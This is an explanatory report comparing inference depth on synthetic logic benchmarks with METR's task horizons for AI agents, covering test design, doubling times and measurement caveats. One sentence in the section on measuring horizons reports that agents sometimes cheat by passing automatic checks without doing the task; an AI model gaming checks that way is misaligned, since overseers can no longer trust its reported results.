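# Deductive inference depth and the growth of AI agents' task horizons

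## What the two measures are and why they are compared

Inference depth and task horizon are two measures of how far a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can go before it fails. Inference depth is the number of inference steps on the longest path from a logic problem's premises to its conclusion. Task horizon is the length of practical task, mostly in programming, that a model acting as an agent completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the task horizons of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. It is an open question whether the depth of deduction that models can manage rises along with the task horizon, and for what reason.

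### A deduction and its depth

If Alice is a cat, every cat is a mammal, every mammal is a vertebrate, and every vertebrate is an animal, then Alice is an animal. Reaching that conclusion from the one fact and three rules takes three steps. The fact that Alice is a cat and the rule about cats imply that she is a mammal. The rule about mammals then implies that she is a vertebrate, and the rule about vertebrates implies that she is an animal. The inference depth is three because each step uses the result of the one before, so the steps must be done in order.

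Proofs often branch, which makes their depth smaller than their number of inferences. Suppose we add to the example the fact that Alice holds a policy, and two rules: whoever holds a policy has insurance, and every animal with insurance may board a certain ship. The proof that Alice may board takes five inferences: three to show that she is an animal, one to show that she has insurance, and one to combine the two. Its depth is four, because the insurance step can happen alongside the others. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a study of the network design behind current language models, measures depth by applying every rule that fits the known facts, adding the results to the facts, and repeating. The depth is the number of the round in which the statement in question first appears. For a statement that does not follow, the count runs until nothing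 new appears.

A computer program can produce such problems at any depth an experimenter wants. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator, ScaleLogic, that works backwards from a conclusion. It adds a rule and the premises that the rule needs, then supports those premises in the same way until it reaches the chosen depth. The premises left at the ends become the facts. Replacing "Alice is a cat" with "Alice is a dax" and "every dax is a cat" makes the Alice problem one step deeper, bringing its depth to four. The question, the answer and the three old rules stay the same. Wang and colleagues also use invented words, so knowledge about real cats is of little help to a model. Each new premise uses a word that occurs nowhere else, so every statement has exactly one derivation.

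The generator also has to discourage guessing, so it gives each problem several candidate conclusions. Each has its own proof of the same depth, but the generator removes or negates a single premise in every proof except one. It also adds a few distracting rules. A model may therefore have to follow several chains to find the one that holds, and make many more inferences than the depth suggests, because depth counts only the steps that must come in order.

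These problems are closed-form deductions, meaning that the prompt contains all the premises and the model answers once, without tools or feedback. A model's reliable depth is the greatest inference depth at which its accuracy is at least a stated level. If a model gets 95% of problems right at depth 4, 80% at depth 8, 50% at depth 14 and fewer beyond that, its reliable depth is 8 at the 80% level and 14 at the 50% level. The 50% level is informative only where guessing would score well below 50%, which excludes problems with two equally likely answers. In *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim compared accuracy with chance instead, and most of the eight models they tested did no better than chance beyond depth 10.

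### An agent and an hour of work

An agent is a model that acts, sees the result and acts again. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works in a terminal, the text window programmers use to control a computer. The agent issues commands, reads their output and decides what to run next. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools and manages this loop.

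Kwa and colleagues work mostly at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. One of their tasks, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes, is to infer from example files how data in one format turn into data in another, then write a program that makes the conversion. An agent might open a few files, guess the rules, write the program, run it on the examples, notice for itself that some of the output does not match and change the program. The agent passes or fails on an automatic check of the end result.

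METR measures a task's length by the time people need to complete it. The number of steps an agent takes would be a poor measure because it includes the agent's failed attempts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. METR then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A task horizon given without a percentage is the 50% horizon.

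In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of "serial human labor" that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. This differs from the time an agent can keep running, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements. The 50% rate describes tasks at the horizon as a group, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take people the same amount of time evidently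 differ a good deal in how hard they are for a model, probably more than machine-made deductions of the same depth do.

### Chain of thought and reinforcement learning

Two techniques come up in both settings. One is chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers. On the Alice problem, the model would write that Alice is a mammal, then that she is a vertebrate, and each line would become part of the text it uses to produce the next. Without chain of thought, the model has to get from the premises to the answer without writing down intermediate results.

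Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model makes its own attempts and earns a reward for good ones, which makes similar attempts more likely. For the models discussed here, the reward comes mostly from an automatic check of the final result. Wang and colleagues, for instance, can reward the right choice among the candidate conclusions without grading the proof. Software tasks with automatic checks can be rewarded in the same way. According to the METR note, anything a program can grade can serve as an environment for RL.

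### Why depth might stand in for the horizon

Both measures concern how long a chain of dependent steps a model can handle. This is clear for deduction. It is also true for tasks, because METR counts work as a single task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The other 999 problems add nothing to the task's length, for much the same reason that the insurance step in Alice's proof adds nothing to its depth. METR's typical long task is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

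If the two measures did move together, a logic test of depth could substitute for measuring task horizons, with far less work. Anyone could run it in an afternoon and make it harder at will, because a generator produces deductions and their answers automatically, at any depth. To measure horizons, Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A single evaluation at METR involves about a thousand runs and takes at least one to two weeks, and METR's current tasks no longer give reliable values above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

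Inference depth counts logical steps, while the task horizon counts minutes of human work. A minute of programming may contain several inferences or none, since people also read, type and look things up. The steps in the two kinds of task also depend on each other differently. Huang and colleagues measure the depth of an agent's task by the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the last output before choosing its next commands. A closed-form deduction of any inference depth needs only one turn by that count, since there is no output to wait for. In the file-conversion task, by contrast, the agent can learn some of what it needs to know only after it has acted.

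After reading transcripts of the agents' runs, Kwa and colleagues judged that better logical reasoning had contributed to the growth in horizons, along with better tool use and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes. Yet they attributed only 6 of 31 failed runs by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic, and 7 of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model that writes a long chain of thought. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks. Still, if about four failures in five have some other main cause, deeper deduction alone could not account for much of the growth.

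### Three possible answers

The same error process may govern both measures. Each step in a proof or a programming task would carry a small chance of error, so longer chains would fail more often. A model's step accuracy (the probability that it gets one step right, given a correct state before it) would then determine both its reliable depth and, given the number of steps per minute of task length, its horizon. If so, success rates should fall with length along curves of the same shape in both settings, with the same ratio between the lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. A model with twice the reliable depth of another should also have about twice the horizon, even if both were released in the same month.

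Alternatively, the two measures may share a cause but not a process. The obvious candidate is RL that improves chain of thought, which could lengthen both the deductions and the tasks that models can complete, even though models fail at the two for different reasons. Depth and horizon would then rise together from one generation of models to the next, but their success curves could differ in shape, and the two measures would be only loosely related among models with similar training. Training a model on deductions alone and measuring its task horizon before and after could help distinguish these explanations. The horizon should lengthen if both measures depend on the same step accuracy, but it could stay the same if they share only a cause. Wang and colleagues have done roughly half of this experiment. Training on their logic problems raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by up to 10.66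 percentage points, but the benchmarks tested mathematics and general reasoning, not performance as agents.

The remaining answer is divergence, where one measure grows and the other does not. An agent that can notice and fix its mistakes might complete longer and longer tasks without getting better at unaided deduction. The clearest signs of divergence would be horizons that grow many times over while reliable depth barely changes, or two measures that rank the same models in different orders. Unequal growth is weaker evidence. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, whereas outside that range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A modest gain in ability could therefore raise a horizon from three minutes to thirty, and depth would seem to lag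 behind only because horizons are measured in human time.

The fact that both measures rise over time is weak evidence about how they are related, because nearly any two abilities that improve with each year's models will correlate. Either a common error process or a common cause would produce this correlation. Comparisons among models of the same date and the shapes of the success curves provide stronger evidence.

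### What researchers have published

Searches of preprints and the wider web found no published study that plots inference depth, or reliable depth, against task horizon. Readers could easily assume that one exists, because Wang and colleagues use "horizon" to mean the number of inference steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) come closest to connecting the two measures in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They give a model a list of words, each with a number attached, then name words turn by turn and ask it to keep a running sum. The model only has to look up numbers and add them, without planning or outside knowledge. They define the horizon as the step at which the share of error-free runs drops below 50%, a threshold they chose by analogy with Kwa and colleagues. They show algebraically that if accuracy is the same at every step and the model never corrects itself, ever smaller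 gains in step accuracy are enough to keep the achievable length doubling. METR's trend could therefore come from small improvements per step, but the paper does not show that it did, and a step in a running sum has no fixed length in human minutes.

Other studies use only one of the two measures, human time or number of steps. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends horizons in human time to reasoning tests, including GPQA, a set of science questions. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits METR's type of curve to mathematical puzzles, but warns that the curve is a convenient shape and doesn't explain how a model's reasoning breaks down. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) counts steps instead. It measures an agent's task by the fewest actions needed to complete it and lengthens the task by inserting intermediate actions, much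 as ScaleLogic inserts premises.

The comparison lacks a rate for converting task time into dependent decisions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that METR's horizons can inform an estimate of step accuracy once they are calibrated to the decisions a particular task requires. For the file-conversion task, that would mean knowing how many dependent decisions its 56 minutes contain.

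## How deep current models can reason in synthetic deductions

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, solves logic problems written in the programming language Prolog with high accuracy up to an inference depth of 16. Most of the models tested on these problems are close to guessing beyond a depth of 10. In other tests, the reliable depth of a single model ranges from fewer than 5 steps to at least 50, depending on the kind of problem. Part of that range comes from differences in how researchers build the tests.

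### How a depth test works

A depth test should lengthen the proof without changing anything else about the problem. ScaleLogic therefore allows only one derivation per statement, because a second might be a shortcut that makes the problem shallower than its label. Wang and colleagues also choose at random which premise to remove or negate in the proof of each false candidate, so a model can't learn where the gap will be. The model puts its answer between two markers, and a program compares it with the correct one. An answer in the wrong format counts as an error.

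Irrelevant facts can matter as much as depth. In *seqBench*, Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) had models plan routes through a maze with locked doors, using a list of facts about which rooms connect and where the keys are. On routes of 40 to 60 actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, succeeded more than 70% of the time when no irrelevant facts were added to the list, but about 20% of the time when the most were added. A model's reliable depth is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much irrelevant material it had to ignore.

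The most recent test of depth, ProloNg, has no added distractors. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) report the full study in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*; the conference version appeared as *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*. They note that well-known older test sets, such as ProofWriter, went no deeper than five steps. ProloNg has 100 programs at each even depth from 0 to 22.

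A Prolog program consists of facts and rules. The rule "p(X,Y) :- q(Y,X), s(X)." means that p holds between X and Y if q holds between Y and X and s holds of X. X and Y swap places in q, so a model has to keep track of which object is which. Each program comes with two queries, one provable and one that fails because the generator altered a single fact. The model has to say whether the query follows from the program. An ordinary Prolog interpreter checks the official answers, taking about half a second for the largest programs.

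Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe these proofs as simple chains because at most one rule can establish each statement, so the model never has to choose between rules or go back after a wrong choice. But most rules have two or more conditions, each of which needs its own proof, so the proofs branch and get wider as they get deeper. Depth is the only setting the researchers change, but the amount of work grows much faster than depth does. At depth 10, the median program has 95 rules and takes up about 2,500 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write). At depth 22, it has more than 2,400 rules, all of which the proof uses, and takes up 62,000 tokens.

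### Where models fail on Prolog problems

The study tested eight models released between February and April 2026, all of which reason before answering. They make almost no mistakes at shallow depths, so they can evidently interpret the notation correctly. GPT-5.5 remains highly accurate to depth 16 but falls to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 stays close to GPT-5.5 through depth 12, drops sharply between depths 14 and 16, and ends near chance at depth 22. The other six models decline earlier.

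Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy and the threshold for reliable depth must be higher here. At an 80% threshold, GPT-5.5's reliable depth is probably 16 or 18. At depth 20, it answered 67% of 200 queries correctly, which is clearly better than guessing. Alnegheimish and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that all models fail to beat chance as depth grows, but GPT-5.5 does beat chance at depths up to 20.

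As the programs grow, many of the models answer "unprovable" more often, whether or not the query is provable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open-weight model tested, gave that answer for 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its overall accuracy was about 47%, close to the 50% it would have scored by always answering "unprovable".

Even the correct rejections were often poorly founded. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries at depth 22, but its reasoning identified the altered fact in only 34 of those cases. In 21 others it blamed a fact that was actually provable, and in the rest it gave a vague argument or none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the altered fact in 11% of its correct rejections. These counts are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI publishes only a summary of its models' reasoning, and the researchers used GPT-5.5 itself to sort the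 explanations, checking a tenth of them by hand. Still, accuracy on the unprovable queries clearly overstates the models' deductive ability.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, even though most models in the study were allowed 64,000. Copying out a typical program of depth 22 would take three times as many tokens as they wrote, so they can't have written out the whole proof. Their failures at that depth therefore look more like the result of skipping most of the calculation than of making a slip in it. A larger allowance would probably not have helped them unless something also led them to use it. Alibaba's two Qwen3.5 models, by contrast, often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10, and might do better with a larger allowance.

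To separate the effect of depth from that of longer text, the researchers generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at several depths within each, so that every query came with the same amount of text. The average accuracy of four open-weight models fell from 85.5% at depth 0, where the model only has to find a fact, to 68.3% at depth 10. In the original test, where shallow problems also had short programs, the same models fell from 99.1% to 69.8%. Depth therefore lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points when text length was fixed, compared with 29 when length grew with depth. Longer text also lowered accuracy considerably by itself. At depth 0, the models almost never missed a fact in a program of 133 tokens, but missed about one in seven in a program of 2,600.

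This experiment doesn't isolate depth completely. A deeper statement in the same program still depends on more rules than a shallow one, so the number of inferences rises with depth. A cleaner test would compare a narrow proof with a wide one of the same depth.

Searches found no depth test of models released after April 2026, so the figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the most recent available and may well understate what the newest models can do.

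### Three kinds of step, one model

Differences are much larger when the kind of step changes. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave models a starting state and a list of 5 to 50 operations to perform in order, and required them to write down the state after each operation. The list specifies every step, so the models don't have to search for the next one.

One family of tasks uses a three-by-three grid of numbers, which the model rotates or rearranges. Another uses seven variables that hold different digits, which the model moves around or changes by simple arithmetic. The last describes alliances and rivalries among ten people. Each operation adds a new relationship, and the model must update every other relationship that follows from it, since an ally's ally, for example, is also an ally. Each family has 40 trials for each of five models at each of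 ten depths, for a total of 6,000 trials across the three families.

Chapra and colleagues then estimated a step accuracy for each model and family by assuming that every step is equally likely to go wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had the best overall results:

| Task family | Fitted step accuracy (95% interval) | Accuracy at depth 5 | Accuracy at depth 10 | Accuracy at depth 50 | Correct answers that contain a wrong step |
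|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.929 (0.918–0.937) | 58% | 25% | 10% | 21% |
| Variables | 0.987 (0.985–0.989) | 98% | 90% | 55% | 8% |
| Alliances | 0.863 (0.836–0.882) | 35% | 5% | 5% | 56% |

At the 50% level, Claude's reliable depth is at least 50 on the variables task, between 5 and 10 on the grid task, and below 5 on the alliances task. Its depth therefore varies more than tenfold across tasks that all consist of following instructions.

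Other models don't show the same ratios. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash has a step accuracy of 0.930 on the grid, practically the same as Claude's. With variables, though, it answers correctly in 30% of all trials, compared with 71% for Claude. We can infer rather little about how two models compare on one family from how they compare on another.

Chapra and colleagues suggest that current language models struggle with the alliance tasks because their architecture offers no good way to keep ten people's relationships separate. A simpler explanation for at least part of the result is that one "step" in these tasks can require many inferences, since ten people form 45 pairs and a new alliance may change the status of many of them. The layout of the answer also matters. At depth 15, Claude solved none of 20 problems under the standard instructions, and none when it had to restate all the relationships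 after every operation. It solved 20% when the prompt labelled each person's position with a numbered slot. That is still poor, but labels should not have made a difference if the limit were architectural.

Here too, models sometimes reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Across the benchmark, 14.5% of correct final answers came after at least one wrong intermediate step. The share was much higher in the alliance family, where models have little real success and lucky guesses make up more of the correct answers. Some of these cases could in principle be valid reasoning by an unexpected route, but Chapra and colleagues examined 20 from the alliance family and found none that were.

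The fitted step accuracies need some caution because they can overpredict results at depth 5. An open model from DeepSeek has a fitted accuracy of 0.955 per step with variables, which implies about 79% correct answers at depth 5, but it got 38%. On alliances, the fit predicts 48% for Claude at that depth, but Claude got 35%. The narrow intervals in the table reflect only the number of trials, and would hold only if every step were equally accurate.

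All five models are also old, and the study included no reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or DeepSeek-R1. The absolute depths are therefore very weak evidence of how deeply models from 2026 can reason. The differences between task families could still hold for newer models, but confirming that would require testing models trained to reason.

### Carrying out steps and searching for a proof

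Researchers use "depth" for two things. In the grid tasks, it is the number of known steps a model has to carry out. In many proof problems, the model also has to find the steps that lead to the conclusion. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures the difficulty of this search by lookahead, the number of rounds of search a model needs before it can be sure of the right first step.

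Suppose again that Alice is a cat and we want to show that she is an animal. If the only rule about cats is that they are mammals, the first step is obvious, and the lookahead is 1 however long the rest of the proof is. Now add that every cat is a hunter, every hunter is a prowler and every prowler is a thief. A model then has two rules about cats to choose from, and it can't tell which one leads to "animal" until it has followed both for three steps. The lookahead has risen from 1 to 3, while the inference depth is 3 in both cases.

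Some earlier tests made reasoning models look nearly perfect because they required little lookahead. On the hard problems of NLGraph, an older benchmark in which a model looks for a path through a network, DeepSeek-R1 scored 96% and OpenAI's o3-mini 99%. The networks were large, but Rameshkumar and colleagues calculate that the average lookahead was below 2. They generated new problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and presented each network in two versions. In the first, the model saw a list of numbered connections and had to give a complete path. In the second, each connection became a sentence with invented words, such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi", and the model only had to name the next step of the proof.

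With numbered connections, the reasoning models' accuracy dropped at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and earlier if more branches led away from the start. With sentences, it collapsed at around 16 to 32 and then settled near the rate expected from guessing among the branches. The underlying networks had the same structure in both versions, and the sentence version asked for only one step instead of a whole path, which should if anything be easier. Turning the connections into sentences still cut the lookahead the models could handle several-fold, though part of the drop may be because the sentences make the problems much longer. Large differences between kinds of problem therefore persist in models trained to reason, at least in those from early 2025.

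ScaleLogic's problems, which each offer four candidate conclusions, also require search. Wang and colleagues tested six models on the richest version of the logic, which includes "and", "or", "not" and rules that apply to everyone. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long chain of thought, scored close to chance by depth 8, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so by depth 20. The four reasoning models stayed above chance to greater depths, but their accuracy fell markedly beyond depth 12. The best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, was still above chance at depth 32.

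These curves are imprecise because there were only 30 problems at each depth. At depth 28, Qwen3.5 answered about 40% correctly, or 12 problems. Guessing among four candidates would do that well about one time in twenty. A far smaller model that Wang and colleagues trained on this kind of problem also scored 40% at that depth, so familiarity with the format probably accounts for some of the differences between models.

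Sinha and colleagues argue that failures on long puzzles are mostly failures of execution, because models start with the right plan and follow it for many steps before they go wrong. Rameshkumar and colleagues' analysis of 40 failed attempts by DeepSeek-R1 gives this some support. In 28 of them, the model overlooked a connection that was in its list. It typically then continued correctly along the wrong branch and, in half of the cases examined, reported that no path existed. These lookup mistakes are failures of execution, even though the model made them while searching.

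The same study tested networks with no branches, where a model only has to keep finding the next connection. Models got further on these than on branching networks, but their accuracy still fell at large depths. When the connections appeared in the order the model needed them, all the models were almost perfect, so models can evidently handle long sequences when the next premise is easy to find. Search may also matter, since accuracy fell earlier on networks with more branches. But those networks also have more connections to look up, which could explain the earlier drop instead.

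### Depth and the number of inferences

Sinha and colleagues' running sum shows that models can execute many steps when each step is simple. In one version, the model receives all the words at once and reports only the total. At the 80% level, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 432, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. GPT-5's figure is more than a hundred times the depth that GPT-5.5, a newer model, reached on the Prolog problems.

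Most of this gap comes from what each test counts. Someone could add the 2,176 numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after 12 rounds. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the single-turn task could in theory be done in parallel. By the definition of inference depth used for proofs, GPT-5's result could therefore count as a depth of about 12. Conversely, a typical Prolog program of depth 16 has 666 rules, and the proof goes through all of them. If we count individual operations instead of depth, the two results differ by a factor of about three. This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that the total number of inferences limits current models at least as much as the number that must come in sequence.

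The depth to which a model can reason reliably therefore depends on both the model and the family of problems. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it varies more than tenfold between families, and for the reasoning models in Rameshkumar and colleagues' study it varies several-fold when only the presentation changes. Comparing depth with task horizons would require giving every model the same test. The choice of test would still affect the result, since Claude and Gemini do equally well on the grid but differ widely on problems with variables.

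## How task horizons are measured and how fast they have grown

The task horizon of the best AI models grew from two seconds in 2019 to about five hours by the end of 2025. Most published horizons come from METR, which tests the models on a common set of tasks. This avoids the main difficulty with depth tests, where a model's result depends heavily on which test is used. The growth is hard to dispute, but estimates of the doubling time range from three to seven months.

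### From a set of tasks to a horizon

METR's original suite, which Kwa and colleagues describe, has 170 tasks. The shortest are 66 single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours, such as fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, which takes nine minutes. The remaining seven are eight-hour machine learning research problems from RE-Bench.

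METR measures a task's length by paying software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do it as fast as they can. These workers have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the length is one hour. Failed attempts don't count, though people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

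METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold. According to METR's measurements page, it then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, with a limit on time and tokens. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the level a skilled person reaches. Staff also look for runs in which the agent cheated by passing the automatic check without doing the task, and correct those scores.

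The curve that METR then fits for each agent gives the probability p of success at a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. Kwa and colleagues write it equivalently as p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). METR chooses the h and β that best match the agent's passes and failures. When t equals h, p is one half whatever β is, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

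On the original suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that cites METR's report on the model. An 80% chance means four successes for every failure, so (137/25)^β = 4 and β is about 0.81. With this β, GPT-5's predicted chance of success is 66% on a one-hour task and just over 25% on an eight-hour one.

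The curve that Kwa and colleagues fitted has only two parameters, so it can't capture every change in the data. It smooths over a jump they found in success rates between tasks of less than a minute and longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 models with a more flexible curve and got horizon estimates that predict results better.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fit a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that horizons double at regular intervals, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. They trust this slope more than any single horizon because, if METR picked unusually hard tasks, every model's measured horizon would be too short but the slope would be about the same.

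### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 50% horizon is almost 11 times the 80% horizon, a ratio about twice GPT-5's. This gives a β of about 0.58 in the formula, so the model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so it implies a 20% chance of success on tasks of about 52 hours, though the suite had no tasks that long.

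A gap of this size can arise even if a model rarely fails at tasks within its ability, because some tasks near its horizon are beyond it, as about a third were for GPT-5. A model that can't do some half-hour tasks at all but can do some that take a day will have a shallow fitted curve. The 80% horizon therefore depends on both the range of tasks a model can do and how consistently it does them.

The 50% and 80% horizons can also change by different amounts from one model to the next. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5's advantage was mainly on longer tasks. Noise could explain some of the difference, since over the whole period to early 2025 the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, about the same rate as the 50% horizon.

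Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he asks for results at 95% or 99%. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and that it expects the trend there to be similar. This is a reasonable answer about the speed of growth, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know how long a task they can hand over with confidence. The 80% horizon is a better guide for that purpose.

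### The trend and its competing doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of its estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The table shows 50% horizons for some of the leading models on both suites.

| Model | Released | Original suite | January 2026 suite (95% interval) |
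|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | not re-estimated |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes (170–729) |

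METR calculated doubling times from both suites, each for three periods:

| Models released since | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the old values for models before 2023) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the difference comes from the choice of period. On the original suite, the doubling time drops from 196 days to 109 when the trend is fitted from 2024 onward. Switching to the new suite reduces it further, to 89 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which makes the trend steeper. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold on the original suite and 91-fold on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty because it had no strict rule for selecting them. METR also changed its testing software,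 but this had only a small effect.

Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly about four months. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizons. This is close to METR's own estimate of 131 days for models since 2023. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the four-month figure to METR's original plot, but that plot showed seven months.

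These rates lead to very different forecasts within a year. A horizon grows 3.6-fold if it doubles every 196 days, sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

Progress on software tasks probably sped up around 2024, since the acceleration appears on the original suite as well as the new one. Other measures give this some support. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated, because developers have focused on these areas and answers there are easy to check automatically. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes a METR investigation in which Anthropic's models improved on a broader index of benchmark scores 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

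The figure of 89 days is less certain because it rests on a short period and few models, and METR gives no interval for it. Doubling times can also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' paper, models from 2024 gave a doubling time of 143 days on METR's own tasks but about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the SWE-bench time estimates are too low for the easier problems.

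### The correction of March 2026

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are scarce. The correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12.

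A penalty like this tends to flatten the curve. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length, which would explain why the mistake inflated the newest models' horizons in particular. The January table predates the correction, so its values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 may be somewhat too high and its recent doubling times slightly too short. The effect on the trend is small, because even a 20% cut is only about a third of a doubling, and the horizon doubled more than six times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

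### Why the newest values are weak

METR built the original suite for models with much shorter horizons. The tasks behind the first calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to a February progress report (METR, 2026). Estimating a 50% horizon requires many tasks that the model fails and many that it passes. Once a model passes nearly every task, its estimated horizon depends on a few very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

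Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon was estimated at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The lower end is practically the same as the January estimate for Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The 12-hour estimate came only weeks later, and she takes it as a sign that her forecast was too cautious, though she doesn't take the number literally.

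The human times are also least certain for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Errors in those estimates directly affect the horizons of the newest models but have little effect on GPT-4's horizon, which is only a few minutes.

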